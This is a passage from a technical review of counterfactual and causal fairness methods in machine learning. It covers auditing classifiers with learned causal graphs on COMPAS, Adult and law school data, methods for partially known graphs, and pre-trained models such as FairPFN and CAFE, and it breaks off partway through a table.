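Next, they fit a structural causal model to each graph and use it to generate a counterfactual version of every person in the test set. They then count how many of the classifier's decisions change. The positive switch rate is the share of negative decisions that become positive when A changes, and the negative switch rate is the share of positive decisions that become negative. Each graph gives its own rates, and the spread across graphs gives an interval.

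They first tried this on 1,000 artificial records with a binary attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table gives the positive switch rate of a logistic regression when A changes from 0 to 1, under different background assumptions.

| Assumption given to the algorithm | Graph entropy | Positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 20.5% | 0–60.0% |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.37 | 57.9% | 50.0–66.7% |
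| Stricter ordering | 0.15 | 57.6% | 50.0–62.6% |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.54 | 0.4% | 0–6.7% |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.83 | 18.4% | 0–59.2% |

Without any assumptions, the audit is almost uninformative, mainly because each equivalence class contains several graphs. Sampling noise matters less, since the 100 resamples produced only two different classes. There were 327 graphs in all, compared with 109 when A had to come first. A is therefore a cause in a third of the graphs, and the average switch rate of 20.5% is roughly a third of 57.9%. Adding one piece of common knowledge, that nothing in the data causes A, was enough to reveal the discrimination.

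The fourth row shows the risk of a mistaken assumption. In the graphs that remain after forbidding the arrow from A to X₁, changing A does not change X₁, and the classifier looks fair with high confidence. An auditor who forbade that arrow by mistake would get a wrong answer with a narrow interval, because the interval covers only disagreement among graphs that fit the assumptions, not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

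The audit on the COMPAS data covered Black and White defendants and used classifiers that did not take race as an input. With no background knowledge, 100 resamples gave 1,061 graphs. Requiring that race, age and sex come before the criminal record variables and have no arrows between them reduced this to 352. Under this requirement, changing White defendants to Black turned 26.5% of the logistic regression's predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, with an interval from 24.5% to 29.1%. The figure was 42.2% for a random forest and 28.8% for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Both ends of the interval for gradient boosting were also 28.8%.

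An interval of zero width shows that the arrows still in dispute made no difference to that classifier. It may still understate the uncertainty, because every model in the collection had linear equations and no hidden variables. Bob's case showed that the choice of equation alone can change a counterfactual considerably.

On Adult, the classifiers did not take sex as an input. Without background knowledge, the audit pointed to an absence of discrimination, but with high uncertainty. When the researchers required age, native country, race and sex to precede all other variables, the audit found unfairness to women with high confidence. The graph became less certain, with its entropy rising from 0.50 to 0.67. They explain that the requirement ruled out arrows that made no sense but had been assigned high confidence by the algorithm, and that the plausible arrows had lower confidence. Low entropy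 therefore does not guarantee a good graph, and the fairness verdict can hold even when entropy is high. The Adult run used only 10 resamples. Each resample yields one equivalence class, so the paper's count of 29 under the ordering requirement cannot be right.

### From indirect to spurious in a heart-failure audit

In those audits the choice of graph mostly affected the size of an effect, but it can also change what kind of effect it is. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, studied the records of 299 heart-failure patients, with gender as the sensitive attribute and death as the outcome. They drew a benchmark graph with the help of a clinical expert and compared it with the graphs from four discovery algorithms. Of the benchmark's 27 connections, ICA-LiNGAM found 10, PC and FCI each found 7, and GES found 6.

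The researchers then sorted the variables into the mediators and confounders of the standard fairness model, once using the benchmark and once using the FCI graph. Associations that run through mediators count as indirect effects, and those that run through confounders count as spurious effects. Under the benchmark, variables such as smoking and blood pressure were mediators. Under the FCI graph, every variable except ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, moved from the indirect to the spurious category. A hospital that relied on the FCI graph would conclude that differences in these variables between men and women were not caused by gender, and might see no reason to act on them.

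The estimated direct effect of gender changed from −6.9% to +3.2%, and the indirect effect from −4.5% to +5.0%. These reversals mean little, because the benchmark estimates had standard deviations above 39 percentage points. The benchmark is also questionable because it reflects one expert's judgement and contains loops, which a causal graph cannot have. The reclassification does not depend on the noisy estimates, but basic background knowledge might have prevented some of it. For smoking to confound gender and death, something would have to affect both gender and smoking, and it is hard to think of anything that could, apart from how patients were selected into the data.

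### What a wrong graph costs

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, studied how unfair a model becomes if its designer trusted a graph that omits hidden common causes of the features. Their law school graph has arrows from race to GPA and LSAT and from GPA to LSAT. They trained a fair predictor on the GPA and LSAT residuals, assuming that the errors of the two scores were independent. They then supposed that the errors had a correlation p, refitted the equations and generated each student's counterfactual scores. They measured unfairness as the average squared difference between the predictions for the real and the counterfactual scores.

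Unfairness rose quickly as p increased from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. It always stayed below that of two models trained without a graph, one with race as an input and one without. The researchers found the same pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from three measures of satisfaction at work.

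This is weaker support for causal methods than it appears. The researchers judged the two graph-free models by how far their predictions lay from the fair predictor's, and did not test how much those predictions changed when race changed, so a model could be rated badly just for using more information. The confounding was also a mild kind, because race remained independent of both errors. The difference in average scores between races therefore still measures the total effect of race on each score, and in a purely linear model the correlation between the errors would make no difference.

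Hidden causes linked to the sensitive attribute are more dangerous. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for them in the standard fairness model. The user sets a limit Γ on how strongly hidden factors may depend on the sensitive attribute, where Γ = 1 means no dependence. The method calculates the largest and smallest direct, indirect and spurious effects compatible with that limit. It can also train a neural network whose worst-case effects stay below a threshold.

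The table compares three networks on artificial data in which a hidden cause affects both the sensitive attribute and the outcome. It gives bounds on each network's effects, averaged over five runs, where zero is fair.

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
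| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Training with the wrong graph still removed most of the indirect effect but left a direct effect of 0.05 to 0.06, though this varied a good deal between runs. Schröder and colleagues also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a US survey of inmates. The unconstrained network predicted much longer sentences for non-White offenders, while the robust one predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in those data, so this case cannot show that the bounds were correct. The guarantee also holds only if Γ is large enough, and nobody can verify that from the data.

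Leaving an arrow out of the graph can distort a measure of discrimination more than a hidden common cause does. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated 10,000 loan applicants with direct discrimination against women built in. They measured the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender changed along forbidden paths only. With the correct graph, the share was 0.430. Without the arrow from gender to the outcome, it fell to 0.012, about the same as in data with no discrimination. Adding an arrow that did not belong gave 0.445. With the strongest hidden common cause they simulated, the lower end of the confidence interval was still about 0.21.

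The asymmetry arises because the score counts only effects along paths in the graph. A missing path therefore contributes nothing, whereas the data can show that an unnecessary arrow has almost no effect. This suggests drawing any arrow whose absence is in doubt. It also gives institutions that audit themselves an incentive to leave arrows out. Comparing approval rates would have been enough to flag the model here, since it approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women. But approval rates also differed by about 7 points in a version of the data where gender acted only through paths that the designers considered acceptable, and where the causal score was zero.

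Group statistics can also be unreliable when the data are faulty. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 common fairness data sets for three problems: outcomes that stand in for what the designers care about, people missing from the data, and other policies of the institution that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate on a loan. Every data set had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. The paper also calculated how large the true unfairness could be for a given amount of error in the data. For a model trained on Adult to satisfy equalized odds, with 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, the true gap could be as large as the measure allows.

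That is a worst case. If 50 women in a group of 1,000 have high incomes, wrong labels for 5% of the group could affect all 50 and make the true-positive rate for women meaningless. Demographic parity was the most robust measure because it does not use outcome labels.

### Background knowledge

Researchers who favour causal methods can reply that they need not learn a graph from data alone. Cohausz (2025), in *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning*, adapted discovery algorithms to include the background knowledge naturally available in fairness problems. The resulting graphs were more accurate, and so were the fairness assessments based on them.

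Background knowledge leaves many possible graphs. With ten variables, knowing that nothing causes the sensitive attribute rules out about 85% of them but leaves some 6 × 10¹⁷. That knowledge is still useful because it rules out the graphs that would hide the attribute's effects, as Valério and colleagues showed with artificial data. Answering a fairness question also rarely requires knowing every arrow, and methods designed for partial graphs take advantage of this. But background knowledge does not help with hidden causes that nobody has thought of, and experts may disagree about it. The two experts whom Kareem and Çeliktaş consulted about their credit graph agreed fairly well about which arrows to draw, and somewhat less about which were acceptable.

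### Testing practices that use no graph

Simple practices, such as removing sex from the inputs or choosing features by a statistical rule, can be applied without a graph, but their effect on fairness still depends on how the data were generated. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this on Adult and five other data sets in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*. They ran discovery algorithms on each data set, listed the graphs in the resulting equivalence classes and fitted equations to each graph with 1,000 slightly different sets of coefficients. They then generated new data sets from these models, tried each practice on them and measured fairness by the gap in true-positive rates between groups.

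The graph that GES learned from Adult linked gender and occupation but didn't show which affected the other. When the researchers assumed that gender affected occupation, dropping other features from a logistic regression sometimes widened the gap by up to 0.15 and sometimes narrowed it by up to 0.13. When they assumed the reverse, dropping features always narrowed it. In a broader search, a rule that keeps the features most strongly associated with income widened the gap by 0.23 under one graph and narrowed it by 0.08 under another that differed by a single arrow. Methods that adjust a finished model's decisions were not much more dependable. Setting separate decision thresholds for each group gave consistent results in 5 of 15 combinations of data set and algorithm, and a method that calibrates predictions while equalizing errors did so in 2.

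On the original data, the same practices changed the gap much less. For Adult, the rule that keeps the strongest features did not change the gap, and removing sex narrowed it by 0.09. A developer who tested only on the original data could conclude that the practices are safer than they are.

Some of the contrasts are weaker evidence than they appear. Monjezi and colleagues defend the arrow from occupation to gender by arguing that occupations shape how society perceives gender. But the Adult variable records a person's sex, and few experts would accept that arrow, so background knowledge would rule out one of the models being compared. Other pairs of models had identical arrows and differed only in their coefficients. The researchers also searched for the pairs that differed most, so their figures show how far results can diverge, not how often they do. Fewer than half of the records generated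 from the GES graphs for Adult were close enough to real ones to pass the researchers' own check.

Removing the sensitive attribute initially did better than the other practices. In the main results for logistic regression, it did not widen the gap on any of the six data sets. On Adult, it narrowed the gap by 0.47 under one graph but by only 0.01 under another. The paper's text also reports that the gap widened by 0.09 under one graph for Adult, which does not match those results. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added a distribution shift by raising the probability of a high income. Removing sex then widened the gap by 0.24 under one graph for Adult and narrowed it by 0.26 under another.

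## Methods that need only part of the graph

Kusner and colleagues' simplest rule, to predict only from non-descendants of A, does not require the whole graph. An equivalence class can often identify A's descendants even when it does not determine the direction of many arrows.

### Sorting the variables

In their 2022 paper, Zuo and colleagues sort the variables into three groups: definite descendants of A, which descend from A in every graph in the class; definite non-descendants, which do so in none; and possible descendants, which do so in only some. Their strict method predicts from the definite non-descendants alone, and their relaxed method also uses the possible descendants.

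Suppose a lender treats marital status as sensitive and also records working hours, neighbourhood, savings and inheritance. A discovery algorithm returns these connections:

- marital status — working hours
- marital status — neighbourhood
- working hours → savings
- neighbourhood → savings
- inheritance → savings

The two lines without arrowheads allow four combinations, but the data exclude one of them. If working hours and neighbourhood both affected marital status, they would be independent overall but associated among people with the same marital status. The algorithm would have recognized that pattern and drawn both arrowheads. Three graphs remain:

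| Remaining graph | Descendants of marital status |
|---|---|
| hours → marital status → neighbourhood | neighbourhood, savings |
| neighbourhood → marital status → hours | hours, savings |
| hours ← marital status → neighbourhood | hours, neighbourhood, savings |

Savings is a definite descendant of marital status, although neither arrow out of marital status is certain. Inheritance is a definite non-descendant, and hours and neighbourhood are possible descendants. The strict method can therefore use only inheritance. The relaxed method also uses hours and neighbourhood. At least one of these is a descendant in every remaining graph, so the relaxed method is certain to use a variable that marital status affects. This is easy to miss when classifying the variables one at a time.

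With dozens of variables, there are too many graphs to list, so Zuo and colleagues prove a rule that classifies a variable without listing them. Call a path from A to the variable possible if it has no arrows pointing back towards A and no direct connections between variables that aren't consecutive on it. The rule depends on which neighbours of A lie on a possible path. If none do, the variable is a definite non-descendant. If A has an arrow to one of these neighbours, or if two of them aren't directly connected, the variable is a definite descendant. Otherwise it is a possible descendant. For savings, the relevant neighbours of marital status are hours and neighbourhood. These two aren't directly connected, so at least one of their lines to marital status must point away from it, and savings is a definite descendant.

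One piece of background knowledge can fix the direction of more than one line in the graph. If the lender knows that neighbourhood affects marital status, then hours cannot also affect marital status, so hours must be a descendant of it. If the designer assumes that nothing in the data causes A, then every line at A points outward and no variable remains only a possible descendant. The designer can then select exactly the same variables as with the full graph. That assumption suits sex at birth, but not marital status or disability.

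Zuo and colleagues tested the methods on 100 random graphs, each with ten variables and twenty arrows, and used linear equations to generate 1,000 records from each graph. They measured unfairness as the absolute difference between the prediction for a person with their actual attribute and the prediction if that attribute were changed. In one version they supplied the true equivalence class with some background knowledge, and in another they learned the class with GES.

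| Model | Unfairness, true class | RMSE, true class | Unfairness, learned class | RMSE, learned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.264 | 0.616 |
| All except A | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.203 | 0.631 |
| Relaxed | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.084 | 1.071 |
| Strict | 0.000 | 1.137 | 0.079 | 1.112 |
| All true non-descendants | 0.000 | 1.065 | 0.000 | 1.079 |

The strict method's guarantee no longer held when the graph was learned from data. The paper reports little difference between the two versions for the relaxed method, but that method's unfairness more than tripled with the learned graph, and the strict method was then hardly fairer than the relaxed one. Results also varied widely around these averages. In about ten of the 100 graphs, almost every variable was a descendant of A.

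With the learned class, the strict method's error was 81% above that of the model with all variables, compared with 5% or 6% for the fair law school models. Most of this increase came from excluding the descendants of A, since even a designer who knew the true graph would have had an error of 1.079. Uncertainty about the graph mattered more with forty variables, where the error was 0.947 for the strict method and 0.746 with the true graph.

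Prediction error rose much less in a data set of 395 students' mathematics grades, with sex as the sensitive attribute. In the learned graph, the descendants of sex were study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Dropping these variables and sex raised the error from 3.49 to 3.51. Unfairness fell from 0.761 to zero, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had generated the counterfactual students from a graph in the same learned class.

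### Constraining average effects

Sometimes the strict method leaves nothing to predict from. In a data set of 32,581 borrowers with age as the sensitive attribute, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, found no non-descendants of age. Their method keeps all the variables and adopts a weaker criterion, interventional fairness:

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X_ad = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X_ad = x))

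Here do(A = a) means intervening to set everyone's attribute to a. X_ad contains the admissible features, through which A may legitimately affect the decision, such as physical strength in hiring for construction work. The equation must hold for every prediction y, every value x of the admissible features and every pair of values a and a′.

Interventional fairness compares the predictions in two imagined populations without matching individuals between them. An auditor does not have to choose between the two equations that disagreed about Bob's income, because both give the same distribution of incomes when everyone is an immigrant. Not matching individuals also weakens the protection. The committee that admits women on heads and men on tails satisfies the criterion, even though every applicant's result depends on their sex.

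Interventional fairness doesn't need a graph in one common case. If A has no causes and no hidden confounders, and no feature is admissible, then setting A to a gives the same distribution of predictions as selecting the people who already have A = a. The criterion is then the same as demographic parity. A graph becomes useful when A has causes, or when some of its effects are acceptable.

The 2024 method trains a predictor to minimize

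average prediction error + λ × (distance between the two distributions of predictions)

where a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. To estimate the distance, it fits the distribution of the variables given their parents and generates artificial people with each value of A. The graph gives a unique answer only if no undirected line joins A or an admissible feature to any other variable. The lender's graph has two such lines. For these cases, Zuo and colleagues suggest averaging the unfairness over the possible directions, but a low average could hide a large effect in one of the graphs.

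Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, penalize the worst case instead. They use the fact that if Z contains all the parents of A, comparing people with the same Z reveals the effect of A:

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) = Σ over z of P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

In the lender's graph, the parents of marital status could be hours alone, neighbourhood alone or nothing. The method makes an estimate for each set and bases the penalty on the largest violation. It needs only the connections around A, so it does not have to list whole graphs.

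In tests with ten variables and a graph learned by PC, the model with all variables had an unfairness of 0.195 and an error of 0.576, compared with 0.128 and 0.747 for the strict method and 0.119 and 0.623 for the worst-case method. The worst-case method was much more accurate than the strict one, but about 60% of the original unfairness remained. A likely reason is that the learned graphs often missed the correct parent set, and guarding against the worst of several candidates gives little protection if the correct one is not among them. Only 44% of the parent sets found from these graphs were correct (precision), and only 27% of the correct sets were found (recall). When the researchers supplied half the true arrows, these figures rose only to 74% and 40%.

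### Graphs over clusters of variables

Learning a graph over every variable takes many independence tests, and their errors accumulate. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) reduces the number of tests by first grouping the variables into clusters. The graph over these clusters has an arrow from one to another if any variable in the first directly affects any variable in the second. The user doesn't need to know the arrows inside a cluster.

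The user's grouping must be admissible, meaning the arrows between clusters cannot form a loop. Suppose education affects occupation and occupation affects income. Putting education and income in one cluster and occupation in another would create arrows in both directions between them. Avoiding such mistakes requires some knowledge of the arrows, although the order of events often helps.

The method then proceeds as follows:

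1. An existing algorithm, CLOC, learns a partly directed graph over the clusters.
2. The method lists the possible sets of parents of the sensitive cluster.
3. If a set of parents is not enough to remove every non-causal association between A and the predictions, the method adds more clusters to it. If the graph is too ambiguous to show which ones, it splits some clusters into single variables and learns the graph again.
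4. For each set Z, it estimates the distribution of predictions under each value of A. It does so by giving every person with A = a the weight 1 / P(A = a | Z).
5. It trains a predictor on all the features, penalizing the largest discrepancy found across the sets.

The second step is harder with clusters than with single variables. In the lender's case, the data ruled out two unconnected parents of marital status. But a sensitive cluster might contain both religion and disability, with one parent cluster affecting only religion and the other only disability. That arrangement does not always produce the pattern that ruled out the lender's fourth graph. CLOC therefore records extra information about which clusters are independent, and the method uses it to decide which sets of parents are possible.

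Chikahara compared the method with its two predecessors on 20 artificial data sets, each with 5,000 records and 45 variables in 15 clusters. The table gives the results for linear data. Unfairness here is a distance between distributions of predictions, so these figures are on a different scale from those above.

| Method | Unfairness, learned graph | RMSE, learned graph | Unfairness, true class | RMSE, true class |
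|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues (2024) | 0.040 | 0.671 | 0.018 | 0.597 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.052 | 0.764 | 0.010 | 0.712 |
| Chikahara | 0.020 | 0.669 | 0.013 | 0.629 |

A model with all variables and no fairness penalty had an unfairness of 0.081 and an error of 0.554. With learned graphs, the cluster method was at least twice as fair as the other two. With the true equivalence class, its advantage largely disappeared, which suggests the method had been fairer because it learned a more reliable graph. With only 15 variables in five clusters, the differences were small even with learned graphs. Unfairness was 0.060 for the cluster method and 0.069 for each of the others.

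In another test, Chikahara deliberately used groupings that created loops. The method's unfairness was 0.072 with five clusters, 0.041 with ten and 0.027 with 15. Dropping the clusters that were definite descendants in the same faulty graph gave 0.069, 0.042 and 0.031, with nearly identical prediction errors. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness. It also means that the list of parent sets and the penalty added almost nothing once the assumption of no loops failed. With ten clusters, a model that omitted only the sensitive attributes was fairer than both, at 0.034, but less accurate.

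For the Adult data, with sex and race as sensitive attributes, Chikahara put marital status and relationship in one cluster, education and native country in another, and left most other variables on their own. Unfairness fell from 0.030 to 0.014 with the cluster method and to 0.015 with both older methods. The cluster method was also more accurate than the older methods. Its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, was 0.829, compared with 0.812 and 0.764 for the older methods and 0.874 without a penalty. The unfairness figures rely on an earlier study's causal graph, which is not known to be correct. A cluster graph also cannot show whether an effect runs through education or native country when both are in the same cluster, which limits its use in explaining a gap.

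### Bounding what the data cannot settle

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues study counterfactual fairness without fully knowing which features A affects or what a particular person's features would have been if A had been different. The second unknown matters when an auditor describes the person by features that A may affect, such as Bob's income, which would have changed along with his nationality. If the description includes no possible descendants of A, they treat the counterfactual probability as determinable from the data. Otherwise they calculate a lower and an upper bound.

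The method sorts the features using only A's immediate connections and some independence tests. In the lender's example, inheritance is independent of marital status, so it is a non-descendant. Savings still depends on marital status among people with the same working hours, and also among people in the same neighbourhood, so it is a definite descendant. To find the bounds, the method considers all 2ᵏ combinations of the k possible descendants in the description and takes the lowest and highest results. These bounds account for uncertainty about which features respond to A. It is less clear that they also account for uncertainty about the equations, which is why Bob had two possible incomes.

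On an artificial data set with 20 variables, Su and colleagues compared the bounds with the true effects for four kinds of people, defined by two binary features:

| True effect | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.446 |
| −0.055 | −0.098 | 0.188 |
| 0.211 | −0.023 | 0.232 |
| 0.146 | −0.102 | 0.197 |

All four intervals contain the true value, but three also contain zero, so an auditor with only the bounds could not have said whether the model discriminated against those people.

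The bounds are more useful as a constraint on a model. Su and colleagues first train an ordinary model on all the features. They then randomly change some of its decisions, with a probability that depends on the person's features. They choose these probabilities to make as few errors as possible while keeping the worst-case counterfactual difference within 0.05. Because the changes are random, two applicants with identical records can receive different decisions.

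In experiments with 20 variables, this reduced unfairness from 0.211 to 0.044 and accuracy from 85.7% to 83.5%. The strict method had an unfairness of 0.057 and an accuracy of 79.5%. When the researchers corrupted the graph by removing or reversing arrows, their method deteriorated less than both the strict method and the 2024 method with its average-effect penalty.

On Adult, unfairness fell from 0.193 to 0.043 and accuracy from 78.7% to 75.3%. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less. If the test data had the same proportion, predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate and perfectly fair. The researchers also picked the "true" graph for Adult at random from the class that PC had learned, so the test could not detect errors in that class.

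### Hidden causes and new data

All five methods assume there are no hidden common causes. Both papers by Zuo and colleagues also exclude selection bias, and Li and colleagues leave hidden variables to future work. Chikahara assumes that no pair of features has a hidden confounder. Su and colleagues use equivalence classes learned by algorithms that require the same assumption. The Adult dataset probably violates this assumption because it doesn't record inherited wealth.

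None of the five papers tested its method under distribution shift. The strict method should have an advantage there, because a predictor that uses only non-descendants of A remains counterfactually fair as long as the arrows stay the same. Methods that penalize average effects can satisfy their criterion by balancing one effect against another. Suppose A raises X₁ by 2 points and X₂ by 1. The predictor X₁ − 2X₂ is fair on average, because the two effects cancel. If A raises X₂ by 1.5 points in a new setting, the same predictor gives a difference of 2 − 3 = −1. The strict method's approval rates could still diverge between groups, for example if the married customers of a new branch had inherited more than the single ones.

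## A pre-trained model in place of a graph

The methods for partial graphs first learn some of the arrows from the user's data. With FairPFN, the user supplies a table of past cases, marks one column as the sensitive attribute and adds the new cases. FairPFN then returns a prediction for each new case without searching for a graph or fitting any parameters.

### Training on artificial causal models

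FairPFN is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and takes a whole data set as its input. It builds on TabPFN, a model that learned to predict labels in ordinary tables by training on millions of synthetic ones. In *FairPFN*, each training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws a random structural causal model. This is a small neural network with many connections deleted, in which each unit is a variable that depends on its parents and on Gaussian noise.
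2. One input becomes the sensitive attribute A, with two possible values. Because it is an input, A has no causes. Some later units become the features, and a unit in the last layer becomes the outcome, which a random threshold turns into yes or no.
3. Running the model produces a biased data set, in which A can affect the features and the outcome.
4. The program cuts every arrow out of A and runs the model again with the same noise. This gives each artificial person a fair outcome.
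5. The transformer receives part of the biased data set, including its biased outcomes. It predicts the fair outcomes of the remaining people from A and their biased features, and the program adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

Training covered about 1.5 million artificial mechanisms and took about three days on one graphics card.

In Bob's case, cutting the arrow that leaves nationality would remove the term 0.2N from his income and leave 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. His fair outcome would be based on that income and would be the same if he had been an immigrant. To predict it, the transformer has to infer the noise from the features, much as Kusner and colleagues did with residuals, but without being given an equation.

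A fair target does not guarantee fair predictions for individuals. Suppose a feature equals U − A when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and a person has U = 0.5. If A is 0, the feature is 0.5 and reveals U exactly. If A is 1, the feature is 0, which shows only that U is at most 1. The best prediction of the fair outcome can therefore change with A, even though the fair outcome does not. These differences cancel on average because the fair outcome is independent of A, so an ideal predictor has the same average prediction in both groups.

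### Averaging over causal models

Training of this kind makes the transformer approximate a formula from Bayesian statistics:

p(y_f | x_b, D_b) ∝ ∫ p(y_f | x_b, φ) p(D_b | φ) p(φ) dφ

Here φ is a complete structural causal model, D_b the biased data set, x_b a new person's features and y_f that person's fair outcome. The first factor is the prediction that would be right if φ were the true model. The second measures how well φ explains the data. The third, p(φ), is the prior, which reflects how often the training program generates φ.

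Suppose two causal models explain a bank's records equally well, and the training program generates the first nine times as often as the second. If the first gives an applicant an 80% chance of a fair positive outcome and the second gives 40%, the prediction is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. The weights come entirely from the prior, and more records would not change them because both models fit equally well.

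Bob's two income equations are such a pair. In one of them, nationality reverses the sign of the noise, which a small random network probably rarely does. FairPFN would therefore tend to favour the other equation, regardless of which one is true of Dutch incomes.

FairPFN moves the causal assumptions from the user's graph to the training distribution. Because it averages over many graphs, one wrong graph can no longer make a biased model look fair. But the assumptions become harder to dispute, because a critic who could point to a missing arrow from race to knowledge in the law school graph now has to argue about whether random networks resemble law schools.

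### Tests with known answers

The researchers first tested FairPFN on six kinds of artificial causal model, with 100 data sets of each kind and between 100 and 10,000 records per data set. They had written the equations themselves, so they knew every person's counterfactual. Two of the competing methods received causal information:

- The predictors of Kusner and colleagues received the true noise terms and the features that A does not affect.
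- The "counterfactual average" received each person's true counterfactual features. It averages an ordinary model's predictions for the actual and the counterfactual person.

Other methods did not use a causal graph. One "unaware" method averages the predictions for both values of the protected attribute A but leaves the other features unchanged. Another, exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR), trains a model under a group fairness constraint.

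FairPFN was on the frontier between accuracy and fairness in 40% of the 600 data sets, meaning that no competitor did better on one without doing worse on the other. Among four methods without causal information, its average rank for removing the effect of A was 1.88. In a wider comparison of seven methods, its average rank was 3.0 for fairness and 3.51 for accuracy. The unaware method outperformed it where A's only effect was a direct one on the outcome, which is unsurprising because switching A is the only correction needed in that case.

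FairPFN's predictions differed from the counterfactual average by 0.00 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Predictors given the true noise terms came no closer. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn the correction from data alone when the data suit its training, as they did here because the protected attribute A always had two values and no causes.

### Real data and assumed graphs

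The researchers then removed the effect of race from predictions on the law school and Adult data. The average effect of race on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01 on both datasets, and its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary model. On the law school data, its predictions correlated with the GPA and LSAT residuals about as strongly as those of a predictor that had the residuals as inputs.

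Results for individuals were less even. Changing a law student's race shifted the prediction by less than 0.05 in every case. For the Adult dataset, the text gives a maximum change of 0.2, but the caption of a supplementary figure gives 0.75. If the larger number is right, race still decided the prediction for at least one person.

The Adult dataset was also an easy test. FairPFN and the unaware method both made predictions that differed from the counterfactual average by 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.04. On the law school data, FairPFN came somewhat closer to that average, with a difference of 0.01 compared with 0.03 for the unaware method.

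All these scores depend on causal graphs. Nobody has observed the same student as a member of two races, so the researchers had to generate the counterfactual students. They took Kusner and colleagues' graph and added arrows from GPA to LSAT and from LSAT to first-year grades. They used the software library DoWhy to fit an equation to each variable, then compared FairPFN's predictions for real and generated students. They did the same with an assumed graph for Adult, a data set for which discovery algorithms produce widely differing graphs. Other graphs would have produced different people and might have produced different scores.

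FairPFN therefore makes predictions without a graph, but checking whether they are counterfactually fair requires one. A bank that chose FairPFN because it did not know the graph could not repeat this check on its own customers' data.

It could check the average effect, though. When A has no causes, as FairPFN already assumes, and the data has no selection bias, that effect equals the gap between the groups' average predictions. *FairPFN* reports a smaller gap than EGR on both real data sets, even though EGR is trained to reduce that gap. The evidence therefore supports the claim about averages better than the claim about individuals, which is the one counterfactual fairness makes.

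### Where FairPFN fails

On artificial data sets with fewer than 250 records, FairPFN sometimes left an average effect of up to 0.2 in either direction. It also tended to overcorrect where A had a strong effect.

A more serious failure occurs when the sensitive attribute has causes, as marital status, disability and race do. FairPFN then behaves like an ordinary classifier and leaves the attribute's effect in place. It still outputs a list of probabilities, so the user gets no sign that the correction is missing. Before relying on FairPFN, a user must therefore know that the sensitive attribute has no causes, which is the same fact that makes partial graphs so much more informative.

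FairPFN corrects for only one attribute at a time. On the law school data, correcting for race made its predictions more strongly correlated with sex than an ordinary model's. In an applicant pool with disparities by both race and sex, correcting for one could therefore make the predictions less fair with respect to the other.

FairPFN also doesn't let the user exempt a path. It aims to remove the total effect of A, so at Berkeley it would try to remove the effect of sex on admission through choice of department, even if the user considers that path legitimate. It produces no graph or breakdown of effects, so it cannot show why a gap exists.

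*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the released version of FairPFN on 120 prediction tasks from US census surveys, using group statistics. FairPFN narrowed group gaps somewhat but lost some accuracy. The paper's own model, FairTFM, offered better combinations of accuracy and group fairness. FairTFM also trains on synthetic tables, but it picks a random feature as the sensitive attribute and penalizes internal representations that reveal it. Compared with the strongest ordinary model of its type, FairTFM narrowed gaps by 32–75% and lost 2–11% in accuracy. FairPFN and FairTFM differ in size and training data, and FairPFN was not designed for these criteria, so the comparison does not show which is better at counterfactual fairness. It suggests that someone who wants equal group rates should train for them directly.

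### Predicting the counterfactual itself

FairPFN returns a corrected prediction but not the person's counterfactual attributes. Two models from 2026 do predict counterfactuals, also without a supplied graph. An auditor could in principle use them to generate the income Bob would have if he were an immigrant, then run any fraud model on the result.

*CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer on artificial causal models with 3 to 64 variables. Given a data set, the facts about one person and a proposed change, the transformer outputs a probability distribution over that person's outcome after the change. The theory assumes that the data include every relevant variable and that each variable equals a function of its direct causes plus noise. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, each graph that fits the data gives exactly one answer, so any remaining uncertainty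 comes from differences between the graphs' answers.

One test has three variables, T, X and Y, each with variance 1 and every pair with a correlation of 0.5. Six graphs fit these data perfectly, one for each causal ordering of the variables. Suppose a person has T = 1, and we ask what Y would have been with T = −1:

| Causal orderings | Change in Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Y comes before T | 0 | 1/2 |
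| T comes first | −1 | 1/3 |
| X, then T, then Y | −0.67 | 1/6 |

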